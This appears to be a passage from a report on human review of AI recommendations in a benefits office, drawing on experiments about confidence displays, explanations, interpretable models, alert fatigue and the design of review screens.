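If a person has to decide every case, the office can still show them the system's confidence and let them judge when to rely on the system. Zhang, Liao and Bellamy tested this in *Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration in AI-Assisted Decision Making* (2020), where participants used census data to predict whether someone earned more than $50,000. Seeing the AI's confidence led participants to rely on it more when it was confident and less when it was not, but their decisions were no more accurate. Zhang and colleagues suggested that people also need knowledge that complements the AI's. Knowing that the system is unsure of a case doesn't help an official who finds it just as confusing.

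In the fact-checking experiment, showing participants the probability improved their accuracy from 68.9% to 72.3%. They did just as well when the display could show only three values (24%, 57% or 81%). An office might therefore be able to show "probably refuse", "uncertain" and "probably grant" instead of exact percentages without reducing accuracy, although the experiment tested numbers, not labels.

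The display also led people to work less on cases where the AI was confident. In the first stage of the experiment, they spent about 40% less time on a statement when the AI's probability was 100% than when it was 50%. Working less on the surest cases is reasonable if the probability is calibrated, and the researchers estimated that it only slightly reduced the quality of people's own evidence. Still, people would have been more accurate if they had followed the AI more often when it was confident. Most of the lost accuracy came from overconfidence in their own judgement. Correcting this would have raised accuracy by 1.7 percentage points, compared with 0.1 for correcting the weight they gave to the AI.

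In the chest X-ray data, Martin (2026), in *Revisiting the ABCs of Working with AI*, found that among equally accurate radiologists, those whose confidence more closely matched their accuracy gained more from the AI, by about half a percentage point for each standard deviation in how closely the two matched. This is only an association, and it was not significant in a smaller sample of 140 radiologists. But it suggests that an office could usefully tell officials how often they are right when they feel sure, as well as how often the system is.

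Raees and Papangelis conclude that measures of trust don't show whether people rely on AI appropriately, so asking officials whether they trust the display won't settle whether it works. In the research they reviewed, various attempts to improve reliance helped in seven studies, made it worse in five and had no clear effect in six.

A further problem is that some language models answer when they should decline. Artificial Analysis, a firm that tests AI models, measures how often a model guesses on questions it cannot answer correctly. The rates it published in October and November 2026 vary widely between leading models, so an office cannot assume that a model will decline a file it cannot answer correctly. The office has to test the model on files that lack essential information.

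### Unfamiliar applicants and a caseload of hard files

Confidence calibrated on last year's applicants may be wrong for this year's. Toma and Yusupov (2026), in *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI*, cite a review in which most radiology models lost accuracy when researchers tested them on data from elsewhere. They also describe models that failed on children's wrist X-rays, where growing bones look different from adult ones. A model can remain confident on such cases because it was not trained to recognize them as different.

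Suppose a change in the benefit rules reduces the system's accuracy on the 700 confident claims from 98% to 90%, while its confidence stays the same. It now decides 630 of them correctly. Together with the officials' 240 correct decisions, the total falls from 926 to 870. The officials don't notice because none of the affected files reach them. The random sample would reveal the problem, since its 135 files would contain about 13 or 14 errors instead of 2 or 3. The office could also act earlier by sending officials every file of a new or unusual kind, whatever the system's confidence. Toma and Yusupov propose a separate program to flag such cases.

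They also object that automating routine cases leaves clinicians with only the most difficult ones, which they expect to make clinicians complacent and less skilled. Their article is an opinion piece, and the loss of skill would take months to appear. But an official might more quickly forget what an ordinary claim looks like. If every file she sees has irregular pay or missing documents, she may stop noticing when a gap is unusual, or begin to suspect applicants whose papers are merely untidy. If the office measured her 80% accuracy on a normal mix of files, that figure might then no longer hold.

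The fact-checking experiment found no sign of this. When people received only the uncertain statements, overall accuracy was 74.7%, compared with the 74.8% the researchers had predicted from people who saw the full mix. The researchers had told participants what share of the uncertain statements was true, which an office could also do. But each participant judged only eight statements under this arrangement, far too few to show what effect a year of difficult files would have.

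An office can make sure officials still see ordinary claims by mixing the random sample of files the system is confident about into their work without marking them. It shouldn't let an official's answer on these files take effect automatically, because she would be right about 87% of them and the system about 98%. If she disagrees with the system, a second official should investigate the claim before anyone changes the decision.

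## What interpretable models and explanations do for a reviewer

A low confidence score can warn an official that a recommendation may be wrong, but it doesn't help her find the mistake. An explanation might help her find it. If she can see that the system refused an application because of one payment on a bank statement, she can look at the payment and decide for herself whether it counts. In most experiments, however, explanations have not helped people find the AI's mistakes, and some have made people more willing to accept wrong advice.

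### One refusal explained in seven ways

Suppose the income limit for a benefit is €1,500 a month. An applicant earns €1,200 and has also received €600 in wages her employer owed her from last year. The rules tell officials to ignore back payments, but the system adds the two figures, gets €1,800 and recommends refusal. The office could explain the recommendation in any of the following ways.

| Kind of explanation | What the official sees |
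|---|---|
| Simple scoring rule | Income above the limit: 4 points. Savings above the limit: 0. Missing documents: 0. Four points or more means refusal. |
| Feature weights | Income +0.9, savings +0.1, two children −0.3. A positive total favours refusal. |
| Highlighted image regions | A scan of the bank statement with the €600 payment shaded red |
| Similar past cases | Three earlier applicants with incomes near €1,800, all refused |
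| Counterfactual | The system would have recommended a grant if monthly income had been €300 lower. |
| Cited sources | Links to both payments on the statement and to the rule on what counts as income |
| Written reasons | A paragraph stating that the applicant's income of €1,800 exceeds the limit |

The scoring rule is the model itself, so the official can repeat the whole calculation. If the model is a simple sum, feature weights also show the actual calculation, and each figure is the model's weight for a feature multiplied by the applicant's value. For a complex model, software has to estimate the figures. One common method makes many slightly altered copies of the application, records how the output changes and fits a simple model to the results. To produce a counterfactual, software searches for a small change that would reverse the recommendation. A counterfactual is a contrastive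 explanation because it concerns why the system recommended refusal instead of a grant.

All seven point to income, but most give the official no reason to doubt the €1,800 figure. The past cases may even mislead her, since those applicants could have earned €1,800 in regular wages. The highlighted scan and the cited sources show her the payment itself. If the bank's description of it includes the word "arrears", she can correct the mistake in a minute, and the cited rule confirms that she should.

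### Faithful explanations and convincing ones

An explanation is faithful if it accurately represents how the model reached its output, but an unfaithful one can still sound right. Suppose the system has learned from old decisions to refuse people from a certain district, but its explanation for a refusal mentions only the applicant's income. The official checks the income, finds it slightly above the limit and confirms the refusal. The office could discover the problem by changing only the district in the file and running the system again. If the recommendation changes, the explanation left out a factor that affected it.

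Fok and Weld (2023) argue in *In Search of Verifiability* that for a single decision, an explanation's faithfulness matters less than whether it helps the person verify the answer. They give the example of a large linear model, whose full list of weights would be a perfectly faithful explanation but too long for anyone to use in checking a decision. A link to a payslip, by contrast, can help an official settle a claim even if the model never used the payslip.

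That argument is good for the back payment but weaker for the district. The official who verifies the income has reached the right decision on that file, but the office still doesn't know that the system recommends grants to people with the same income in other districts. An analyst looking for discrimination across many files needs faithful explanations.

### Explanations that make people agree more

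Many early experiments reported that explanations made people more accurate. Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, noticed that the AI in these experiments was usually much better at the task than the participants. In one of them, people working alone identified fake reviews 51.1% of the time, the AI 87.0%, and people with the AI 74.6%. Anything that persuades people to agree with such an AI will make them more accurate, even if it doesn't help them tell when the AI is wrong.

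Bansal and colleagues therefore used an AI about as accurate as people. Their 1,626 participants judged whether reviews of beer or books were positive, or answered logic questions from a law school admission test. Some saw the AI's answer and its confidence. Others also saw an explanation, either highlighted words in the reviews or a written argument for the logic questions.

For the beer reviews, people alone were right 82% of the time and the AI alone 84%. Together they were right 89% of the time when people saw only the AI's confidence, and 88% when they also saw the words that supported its answer. No explanation significantly improved accuracy over showing the confidence alone in any of the three tasks. For beer reviews and logic questions, explaining the AI's answer made people more accurate when the AI was right and less accurate when it was wrong. Feedback did not prevent this, although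 some participants said they changed their approach after learning they had got items wrong.

Book reviews were an exception, where explanations raised accuracy by about 5% when the AI was wrong. Most people could already judge those reviews correctly without help, so they may have noticed early on that the AI made obvious mistakes.

The researchers also showed people the evidence for the AI's second choice whenever its confidence was low. People then agreed with low-confidence recommendations less often, but their overall accuracy did not improve significantly. An official who doubts a refusal still has to work out the applicant's actual income.

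The benefits office could easily mistake greater agreement with the system for better checking. If the system is right about 900 of 1,000 claims, the official who corrects 40% of its wrong recommendations and overturns 5% of its right ones makes 895 right decisions. If explanations make her accept more of everything, so that she corrects only 30% of the wrong recommendations and overturns 3% of the right ones, the office gets 903 right decisions (873 + 30). She corrects 10 fewer errors than before, but a manager might conclude from the higher total that explanations help her find them. Her sensitivity, measured by d′, is about 1.4 in both cases, so she is no better at telling wrong recommendations from right ones and has only become less willing to override the system.

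*Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* reports a benefit from explanations, but all the diagnostic advice in the experiment was correct. The experiment therefore can't show how explanations affect people's response to wrong advice. Its authors acknowledge that wrong advice could impair people's performance.

### A clear model and an overpriced flat

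An interpretable model might avoid this problem, because people can see the model itself instead of an account of it. Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues tested this in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (2018). Across four experiments, 3,800 online participants estimated the prices of New York flats with a model's help. In the first experiment, some of the 1,250 participants saw the model's formula and others saw only its predictions. The model used either two or eight features of each flat. Its predictions for almost every flat were the same in all versions, so the researchers could attribute differences in participants' behaviour to how the model was presented.

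The two-feature formula included $350,000 for each bathroom and $1,000 for each square foot. People who saw this formula were the best at guessing what the model would predict. But on ordinary flats, they followed its predictions no more closely than people who saw the eight-feature model without its formula. Following the model more closely would have helped, since it was more accurate than the participants.

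The final flat had one bedroom, three bathrooms and only 726 square feet. The formula added $1,050,000 for the bathrooms alone, so the prediction was far too high. Although the formula showed the cause of the error, participants who could see it corrected the prediction less than those who could not. A second experiment, with 750 new participants and prices closer to the US median, had the same result.

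Two changes removed the disadvantage. In the third experiment, people estimated the price of every flat before they saw the model, and those who were shown the formula then corrected the model's errors as well as those who weren't. In the fourth, some participants saw a warning that a flat had an unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms. The warning led them to make larger corrections, and among them the formula no longer made a significant difference.

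Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suggest that the formula gave people so much to read that they overlooked the odd layout of the flat. Anchoring may also have contributed in the first two experiments, because participants had to guess the model's prediction before giving their own estimate. Those who knew the formula would have guessed a high price and then seen their guess on the screen.

The participants were lay people using one simple kind of model, and an experienced estate agent would probably have noticed the three bathrooms. Still, the warning is easy to adapt. A benefits office could alert the official whenever one payment is much larger than the applicant's usual wages, which would direct her to the back payment without explaining the model.

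### Clinicians with a biased model

Jabbour and colleagues (2023) ran a randomised study of AI explanations with 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 US states. The clinicians read about patients with acute respiratory failure, saw their test results and chest X-rays, and judged how likely it was that pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease was a cause. Each clinician saw predictions from an ordinary AI model for some patients and from a systematically biased one for others. Half the clinicians also saw explanations based on the X-ray images.

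| What clinicians saw | Change from 73.0% accuracy without AI, in percentage points (95% interval) |
|---|---|
| Ordinary model | +2.9 (0.5 to 5.2) |
| Ordinary model with explanations | +4.4 (2.0 to 6.9) |
| Biased model | −11.3 (−15.5 to −7.2) |
| Biased model with explanations | −9.1 (−13.2 to −4.9) |

The explanations revealed the bias by highlighting irrelevant features, such as low bone density in patients over 80, according to the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*. With the biased model, clinicians who saw the explanations were 2.3 points more accurate than those who did not, but the interval for this difference runs from −2.7 to 7.2, so a moderate benefit is possible. Even a benefit of 7 points, though, would have left the clinicians about 4 points less accurate than they were without AI.

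*Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a review, describes another experiment in which highlighting added little. Thirty-five neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans. They were right 82.5% of the time alone, 87.7% with the AI's prediction, and 88.5% when software also highlighted parts of the scan. The last increase was not significant. The review rated only eight of its studies (15.7%) as having a low risk of bias.

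One of those eight compared counterfactual images, which show how a picture would have to differ for the AI to change its answer, with two kinds of highlighting. Its 118 participants understood the counterfactuals better and were more satisfied with them. But the participants were not medical experts, and they trusted the counterfactuals more, which is not an advantage when the AI is wrong.

Romeo and Conti (2025), in *Exploring automation bias in human–AI collaboration*, reviewed 35 experiments on over-reliance and concluded that explanations may make a system more acceptable but often fail to improve decisions or reduce automation bias. Rezazade Mehrizi and colleagues, for example, studied 92 radiologists reading mammograms. Heatmaps helped when the AI's suggestion was right but tended to encourage over-diagnosis when it was wrong, apparently because radiologists focused on the coloured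 areas and neglected the rest. In a study by Naiseh and colleagues, 41 participants screened chemotherapy prescriptions with four kinds of explanation, including counterfactuals and examples. None significantly improved participants' ability to recognise wrong recommendations.

Making explanations more or less detailed does not reliably help either. Cecil and colleagues found that complex explanations added to people's mental load in a hiring task, while Jacobs and colleagues found that very simple ones were especially misleading when an AI recommended the wrong antidepressant.

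Romeo and Conti excluded conference papers, including Bansal and colleagues', so their conclusion does not depend on that experiment. However, their total of 19,774 participants makes the evidence on explanations look larger than it is, because about 9,000 of them were in a single study of how people identify aircraft with AI advice.

### When checking is cheaper than deciding

Most of these explanations took effort to use and saved the person little work. Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, argue that people weigh this effort, consciously or not, against the benefit of being right. Someone who receives advice can accept it, check it or work out the answer alone. An explanation should reduce over-reliance if it makes checking the advice much easier than working out the answer.

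They tested this in five studies with 731 people, who had to say which of four exits led out of a maze. A simulated AI suggested an exit and was right 80% of the time. Its explanation was a line through the maze, which crossed a wall whenever the suggested exit was wrong. The researchers varied the reward and how difficult the maze and the explanation were.

In mazes of 10 by 10 squares, the line made no difference to over-reliance, because people could easily solve the maze themselves. In 50 by 50 mazes, where finding a route is slow but following a line is quick, it reduced over-reliance and made people more accurate. The theory also predicted a reduction in 25 by 25 mazes, but the researchers did not find one.

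The second study replaced the line with written directions such as "left, up, right", which contained the same information but took much longer to follow. People with written directions over-relied more than people with the line, and about as much as people with no explanation. In a third, exploratory study, the line turned blue where it crossed a wall. None of the 15 people who saw this version accepted a wrong answer. In the fourth study, raising the bonus for a correct answer from 1 cent to 50 cents also reduced over-reliance. In the fifth, people placed a higher monetary value on explanations when the maze was hard and when the explanation was easy to follow.

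The same reasoning applies to the official. Suppose she would put in an hour's work to avoid one wrong decision. If the system is right 90% of the time, checking a recommendation is worth at most 6 minutes of her time (10% of an hour). Working through the whole file takes 25 minutes, so she accepts the recommendation unread. If a link takes her straight to the doubtful payment and she can check it in 2 minutes, she checks it, assuming she expects the check to reveal any error. If the system is right 98% of the time, a check is worth at most 1.2 minutes, and even the quick one no longer seems worthwhile. A wrong refusal harms the applicant far more than an hour's work would burden the official, so the office can't leave it to her to decide whether checking is worth her time.

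### When the official can verify the answer

Fok and Weld argue that explanations help a person and an AI together outperform either alone only to the extent that they let the person verify the AI's recommendation. A line drawn through a maze lets anyone check that it crosses no walls, and a passage from a trusted encyclopedia lets them confirm Einstein's birthplace. Highlighted words in a film review don't show whether the review is positive, since it can praise the special effects at length and still conclude that the film was terrible.

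Fok and Weld sorted 29 results from earlier papers by whether the explanation let people verify the AI's recommendation. In all five cases where it did, people with the AI outperformed both people alone and the AI alone. This happened in only three of the other 24 cases, and in those three, people who saw only the AI's recommendation and confidence also outperformed both, so the explanations may have contributed nothing. Fok and Weld classified the explanations after the results were public, so the pattern is weaker evidence than a successful prediction would have been.

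An explanation may also allow verification in only one direction. If the AI's line crosses a wall, its route is wrong, but another route to the same exit might exist. Likewise, the word "arrears" proves that the €600 should not count as income, but a low payslip cited in support of a grant can't prove that the applicant has no second job.

The explanation also has to cover the whole question. Fok and Weld consider a maze with three exits, where the AI has to name the nearest one. Showing only the route to that exit does not help much, because the person has to compare all three routes. Similarly, an official deciding which of three benefits would pay an applicant most would need the calculation for all three, not just the one the system recommends.

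Some recommendations can't be verified when the decision is due, because nobody can yet know whether a defendant will reoffend or a borrower will repay. Fok and Weld imagine two identical loan applications that receive identical advice, after which one borrower repays and the other defaults. Under the usual definition, following the advice was appropriate reliance in one case and over-reliance in the other, although the lender couldn't tell the applications apart. Fok and Weld would rather ask whether the lender had good reason to expect the AI to do better than she would. For such decisions, an explanation can at most help a reviewer find a wrong input or a missing fact.

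### How well the two accounts fit the other experiments

Both accounts explain why written arguments for logic questions did not help. Checking an argument takes about as much thought as answering the question, and a flawed argument can look sound. In Bansal and colleagues' survey, hardly anyone who answered the logic questions reported using the explanations to check the AI.

The accounts also fit the results with the biased medical model. A clinician who sees the software highlight a patient's bones has good reason to distrust the prediction. But the patient may still have pneumonia, because a model can be right for the wrong reason. The clinician has to make the diagnosis from scratch, so the explanation has saved no work.

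The maze results support the effort account better than a simple version of the verification account. The written directions let people verify the AI's answer completely, yet people still over-relied on it. In the small mazes, the line also allowed verification, but it made no difference because people could manage without it. Fok and Weld allow for this by treating verification as a matter of degree that depends on the effort it takes, which makes the two accounts similar.

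The flat with three bathrooms is harder to explain. Anyone could have seen in seconds why the price was too high by multiplying $350,000 by three. People missed the error because they did not notice that the flat was unusual, so they had no reason to multiply. Neither account explains much about how people notice that something needs checking. The warning helped people notice, and a confidence score might too.

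The effort account also has the weakness that almost any failure can be made to fit it afterwards, by saying that the explanation did not save enough work. For example, Vasconcelos and colleagues predicted that the medium-sized mazes would be hard enough, then suggested after the experiment that they were not. An office can avoid this problem by timing its officials. If checking a refusal takes 20 minutes with the explanation and 22 without it, the explanation is unlikely to make them check more often.

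The maze experiments also gave explanations an advantage they would not have in an office, because the line visibly crossed a wall whenever the AI was wrong. If a benefits system misreads a payment, its explanation may look exactly like the one for a correct refusal, unless the explanation includes the payment itself.

### The case for interpretable models

The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argues that for high-stakes decisions, organisations should use interpretable models instead of explaining black boxes. An explanation that matched a black box in every case would be equivalent to it, so a simpler explanation must be wrong in some cases. The official then has to decide whether to trust the explanation as well as the recommendation. Rudin also disputes the assumption that interpretable models are less accurate, especially where the data consist of meaningful items such as age, income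 and savings. If a points table is as reliable as a neural network for identifying which applicants to refuse, the office gains nothing from the network's complexity.

One reply is that interpretable models have not made people better at individual decisions. Seeing the model's formula did not improve people's price estimates for ordinary flats, and it made them worse at correcting a large error by the model. Fok and Weld add that experiments have found no significant difference between the decisions people make with inherently interpretable models and those they make with black boxes that are explained afterwards.

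Another reply is that an interpretable model may be less accurate. Income and savings fit easily into a points table, but a scanned letter or a doctor's report does not, and an office that excludes such evidence may make more mistakes. Suppose the interpretable model is right about 880 of 1,000 claims and the black box about 900. An official who corrects 40% of the black box's errors and wrongly overrides 2% of its right recommendations makes 922 right decisions. To reach the same total with the interpretable model, she would have to correct about 50% of its errors. The experiment with flats gives no reason to expect such an improvement.

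The strongest argument for interpretable models is that they help the people who design and monitor a system predict its mistakes. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues could read their model's formula, so they knew it would go wrong on a flat with three bathrooms. They point out that such a case would have been harder to find with a black box. Likewise, an analyst at the benefits office can see in the points table that any month above the limit earns four points, and predict that back payments will cause wrongful refusals. She can have the rule corrected before the system refuses anyone, which protects applicants whose files would have gone to an inattentive official. Readable rules also let the office confirm that the model does not use nationality, or a district that stands in for it.

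An office can therefore have good reason to choose an interpretable model even if it does not show the model's workings on every file. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suggest hiding the details of a model until the user asks for them. The official would normally see only the file and any warnings, but could open the points table when a refusal puzzles her. Whether the applicant has a legal right to an explanation is a separate question.

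### Written reasons from a language model

A language model can write clear reasons for a wrong recommendation as easily as for a right one. In the experiment with logic questions, even arguments written by experts made people more likely to accept wrong answers. Fluent reasons from a model could easily have the same effect.

Letting people ask questions does not necessarily solve this. *Towards Effective Human-AI Collaboration* (He, 2025), a dissertation based on a series of experiments, studied explanations that people could explore in conversation while deciding on loan applications. It found that these explanations, like those based on analogies, may create an illusion of explanatory depth, in which people believe they understand the system better than they do, and this can lead them to over-rely on it.

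However, the evidence on conversation is mixed. Two of the five successes on Fok and Weld's list involved interactive explanations, in experiments where people answered multiple-choice questions. Conversation may help when people use it to ask for something they can check. An official will learn more by asking which payments make up the €1,800 than by asking whether the model is sure.

The written reasons may also not reflect what produced the recommendation. In the trial by Everett and colleagues, for example, the doctors' own answers seem to have influenced GPT-4's analysis. A doctor who took that analysis for an independent opinion would have given it too much weight.

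An office can test for such influences by giving the model the same files twice, with one detail changed the second time. Suppose it replaces local names with foreign ones in 200 files, and 12 recommendations change from grant to refusal. If none of the 12 sets of reasons mentions the name, they may have left out the detail that changed the recommendations. The office should also run the original files twice, because a language model can give different answers to the same question. If about 12 recommendations also change between those two runs, the name may have had no effect.

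For a single claim, the official often does not need to know what drove the model's answer, as long as the written reasons lead her to the evidence. The office can require every factual statement in those reasons to link to its source. A sentence about an income of €1,800 would then link to the two payments on the bank statement, where she can find the word "arrears" and grant the benefit.

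## Designing a review screen that people can use

Links to the evidence help only if officials open them. *Chatbots may make learning feel easy — but it's shallow*, published in Science News Explores, describes an experiment in which about 800 people used a version of ChatGPT that linked to its sources. Only about one in four opened any of the links. They were learning about a topic, not reviewing a decision, but a benefits official may behave the same way if the bank statement is several clicks away and the "Confirm" button is already on her screen.

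### What usability means for a review

The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) divides usability into effectiveness, efficiency and satisfaction in its standard *Ergonomics of human-system interaction* (ISO 9241-11, 2018). Effectiveness includes how accurate and complete people's results are. Efficiency concerns the time, effort, money and materials they use to get those results. Satisfaction covers their physical, cognitive and emotional responses. All three depend on who is using a screen and for what, so an office can't judge a screen's usability from its design alone.

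These components can conflict. Suppose an official confirms 1,000 recommendations without reading them, at three seconds each. She finishes in 50 minutes and 900 of the decisions are right, but the system would have made the same 900 without her. ISO defines efficiency in relation to results, and the office wants a review to reduce errors, so her 50 minutes achieved nothing. A manager who looked only at seconds per file would still rate the screen highly.

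Satisfaction can mislead the office too, since people in the meal experiment disliked the cognitive forcing designs that helped them catch errors.

### The AI stethoscope that many practices stopped using

However, an office can't ignore effort, because people may abandon a useful tool that is too much work to use. *Triple cardiovascular disease detection with an artificial intelligence-enabled stethoscope (TRICORDER)* (Kelshiker, Bächtiger and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial in 205 UK general practices. The stethoscope recorded a patient's heart for 15 seconds, and three algorithms checked the recording for signs of a weakly pumping heart, atrial fibrillation (an irregular rhythm) and valve disease. The researchers randomly assigned 96 practices to receive the device and training, while the other 109 carried on as usual.

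After 12 months, the rate of new heart-failure diagnoses was about the same in both groups (ratio 0.94, 95% interval 0.86 to 1.02). Hinze reports in *Use of AI-enabled stethoscopes in primary care examined* that diagnoses of atrial fibrillation and valve disease did not rise significantly either.

By the end of the 12 months, 70% of practices had stopped using the AI stethoscope or used it infrequently (Digital Health's *AI stethoscope study published in The Lancet* (2026)). Kelshiker blamed extra steps and weak links to patient records (Medcalf, in *AI-enabled stethoscopes show promise for improving diagnosis of cardiovascular conditions*). Clinicians had to enter the results by hand, and they thought integration with the records would increase use more than payment would (Pillay, in *The Algorithm Is Not Enough!*).

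Patients whom clinicians examined with the device were 2.33 times as likely to receive a heart-failure diagnosis as similar patients in the other practices (interval 1.28 to 4.26). This is weaker evidence than the randomised result. Random assignment made the two groups of practices similar on average, even in ways nobody recorded, but the TRICORDER protocol let clinicians choose which patients to examine. They may have chosen patients they already suspected of having heart disease, who would get more diagnoses even if the device were useless. The researchers could match patients on recorded characteristics, but not on clinicians' unrecorded suspicions.

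The biostatistician Thomas Lumley adds in *Waiting for the details* (StatsChat, 2026) that this comparison covers only about half of the examined patients, because the researchers lacked the information to link the others to their records. He accepts that the benefit could be real.

The two results are compatible. Clinicians recorded 12,725 examinations in practices with 701,933 patients, so they examined at most 1.8% of patients. If the examined patients were at average risk and the device multiplied their diagnoses by 2.33, the overall rate would rise by only about 2.4%, which the trial could easily have missed. The trial is good evidence that giving practices this device, with these extra steps, achieves little, but it does not establish how well the device works when doctors use it.

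A benefits official usually has to use the office's main system, but she can ignore an optional checking tool. If she has to copy a reference number into another window to compare a payslip with tax records, she may do it for two weeks and then stop.

### Where the evidence sits and what is already filled in

The office can save her the trip by showing the relevant part of the bank statement beside the income figure. But she may still miss a mistake that is in plain view. In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) asked 2,784 people to check greenhouse gas emissions figures that an AI had supposedly taken from company reports. This is the annotation experiment that Bengio and colleagues cite. Each screen showed the original table, the AI's figure and the rules for what counted.

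Participants caught 82% of errors such as confused digits, and about 77% of errors where the figure came from the wrong year or category. They caught only 31% of the errors they had to understand the rules to recognise. The participants were online workers dealing with technical definitions, so trained officials should do better on rules they use every day.

The back payment in the earlier example is an error of this last kind. The official may see the €600 and the word "arrears" and still not remember that back payments don't count as income. A well-designed screen would show that rule next to the payment. Showing the whole rulebook could distract her from the payment, as the formula may have distracted people from the flat's three bathrooms.

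Preselected answers are another problem. If "Refuse" is already selected when the file opens, an official who presses "Next" has refused the claim without choosing to. Even if no button is preselected, suggesting an answer can make people more likely to agree with it, as in the mammogram experiment. The office can save typing by filling in the applicant's address and reference number, while leaving the decision and any judgement it depends on blank.

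### How many warnings to show

Hospitals have long used prescribing software that shows doctors on-screen warnings, for example when two drugs may interact. O'Sullivan, Starkey and Pirmohamed (2025), in *Exploring Alert Fatigue, Mitigation Strategies, and Enhancing Drug-Drug Interaction Alert Acceptance*, combined the results of earlier studies and found that clinicians overrode 79.8% of drug-interaction alerts (interval 73.0 to 86.7%).

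Alert fatigue occurs when people who receive too many irrelevant alerts begin to dismiss important ones too. It is the usual explanation for a high override rate, but the rate alone does not establish it, because many alerts deserve to be overridden. In the studies O'Sullivan and colleagues reviewed, the share of overrides that were inappropriate ranged from 3.2% to over 90%. In *Alert fatigue measurement in clinical decision support*, Ray, Wilson and colleagues (2026) examined 22 systematic reviews and found that only one gave a usable definition of alert fatigue. They recommend measuring it as a significant, sustained fall in appropriate responses from an established baseline. An office would therefore need to know how its officials responded to good warnings when the system was new.

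*Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue* (Ancker, Edwards and colleagues, 2017) examined what makes clinicians ignore alerts. It used records from 112 primary care clinicians in and around New York, who each typically received over 4,000 reminders a year about things like vaccines and screening. Clinicians were 30% less likely to accept a reminder for each additional reminder per visit. They were also 10% less likely to accept one for each five-percentage-point increase in the share of reminders that repeated an earlier one about the same patient. The number of patients they saw made no difference, and acceptance of new reminders did not decline over the following months.

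The study compared different clinicians, so those who received more reminders may have differed in other ways. Still, it suggests that an office should start by removing repeated and uninformative warnings.

The earlier figures for the benefits office show how much the choice of warning matters. If the screen warns officials only when a payslip contradicts the AI's income figure, they see 39 warnings in 1,000 files, and 77% point to a real error. If it also warns them about crossed-out figures, they see 149 warnings, of which only 34% point to a real error. The extra warnings cover 20 more errors, but because most warnings would then be false, officials may start dismissing the correct ones too.

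The office could let the payslip warning interrupt the official and put the crossed-out figures in a note at the side. In *Monitoring the Implementation of Tobacco Cessation Support Tools*, clinicians responded much more to alerts that interrupted them than to those that did not. That is a reason to keep a few interruptions for warnings that are usually right.

### When only disagreement needs a reason

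Many offices require a written reason when somebody overrides the system but not when somebody agrees with it. Privacy International's *PI alerts regulator about the use of algorithms by the UK Government* describes such a screen at the Home Office, the UK's interior ministry, where a tool recommends immigration cases for enforcement action. According to the campaign group, caseworkers must justify rejecting a recommendation but not accepting one. The group says they also have longer to revise a rejection than an acceptance, so a mistaken acceptance is harder to undo. The Home Office responds, in a document from the UK data protection regulator, the ICO, that staff may accept or reject any recommendation and have no targets for either. Even if that is true, caseworkers still have a reason to accept recommendations, because accepting takes less work.

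Beck and colleagues tested the effect of making it more work to reject an AI's figure than to accept it. Half the participants had to supply the right figure whenever they marked the AI's figure as wrong, while the others only had to mark it. Those who had to supply a figure missed more of the AI's errors but also rejected fewer of its correct figures. Their accuracy was slightly higher (68% compared with 66%), but the difference disappeared when the researchers adjusted for participants' characteristics and the time they took.

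The extra work thus seems to have raised people's threshold for disagreeing without making them better at telling right answers from wrong ones. Whether this helps depends on how good their overrides were. Suppose a long form halves both the catch rate and the false-override rate of the benefits officials, and so halves the effect, good or bad, that each official has on the number of right decisions. The better official, with rates of 40% and 2%, would go from 922 right decisions to 911. The weaker one, with rates of 40% and 5%, would go from 895 to about 898.

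If the weaker official makes half as many overrides of each kind, total harm still rises, from 165 units to about 193. This is because most of the errors she corrected were wrongful refusals, each of which does three times as much harm as a wrongful grant.

Asking officials for reasons lets the office learn why they disagree with the system, and may expose an override that rests on a hunch. A menu of reasons is quick to use but often uninformative. *User Actions within a Clinical Decision Support Alert* examined 1,243 alerts about high blood pressure in patients with kidney disease. Clinicians overrode 59.6% of them, most often with the reason "will repeat the blood pressure measurement". The 98 free-text comments were more informative, for instance explaining that a patient could not tolerate the recommended drug. An office could offer a short menu with an optional text box for both confirmations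 and overrides, since an official who confirms a refusal should also be able to say which fact justifies it.

Corrections should also be easy to make. *Human-AI Interaction Design Standards* (2025) recommends guided corrections, which offer specific alternatives, because they take less effort than typing. Beck and colleagues suggest having one group judge whether the AI is right and another make the corrections. In the benefits office, an official could then reject an income figure with one click and leave the recalculation to a colleague. But she would have to tell the colleague what she had noticed, and the colleague would have to get the correction right. *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* found that failed corrections harmed the combined review more than errors the AI had failed to flag.

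### Help that makes later errors harder to notice

A screen that works well at first may make people worse reviewers over time. *The efficiency-accountability tradeoff in AI integration* (Spatola, 2024) compared three kinds of chatbot help: instructions for doing a task, the answer alone, and both together. According to a later summary of the results, *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop* (Spatola, 2026), help designed for immediate efficiency, especially direct answers, was associated with greater reliance over time. When the system later gave wrong guidance, people who had come to rely on it were less able to detect even obvious errors.

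The 2026 article gives no figures for the size of this effect, so an office can't use it to calculate how many errors a faster screen would cause. But the effect means a short trial of a new screen could be misleading. Officials might process files faster in the first week without making more mistakes, then miss a run of wrong refusals in the third month.

The benefits office's review screen can show an answer, such as "Refuse: income above the limit", an instruction that leaves the judgement to the official, such as "Check whether the €600 payment is for an earlier period", or both. Spatola's results are a reason not to show only the answer.

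### The benefits screen before and after

Suppose the office's current screen opens with the recommendation to refuse already selected. The official can confirm it with one click. To check the income figure, she has to open the documents tab, find the bank statement in a list, open it, look for the payments and then search the manual for the rule on back payments. If she disagrees, she has to fill in and submit a form with twelve fields.

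The new screen still shows the recommendation, but neither decision is selected in advance. It shows the month's bank statement beside the income figure, marks the two payments the system counted, and puts the rule on back payments next to them. She labels each payment "wages", "back payment", "refund" or "other", and the screen recalculates the income. She then chooses to refuse or grant, and her labels serve as the reason for either decision.

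| What the official does | Steps before | Seconds before | Steps after | Seconds after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts without checking | 1 | 3 | 3 | 9 |
| Checks the income figure | 5 | 120 | 0 | 20 |
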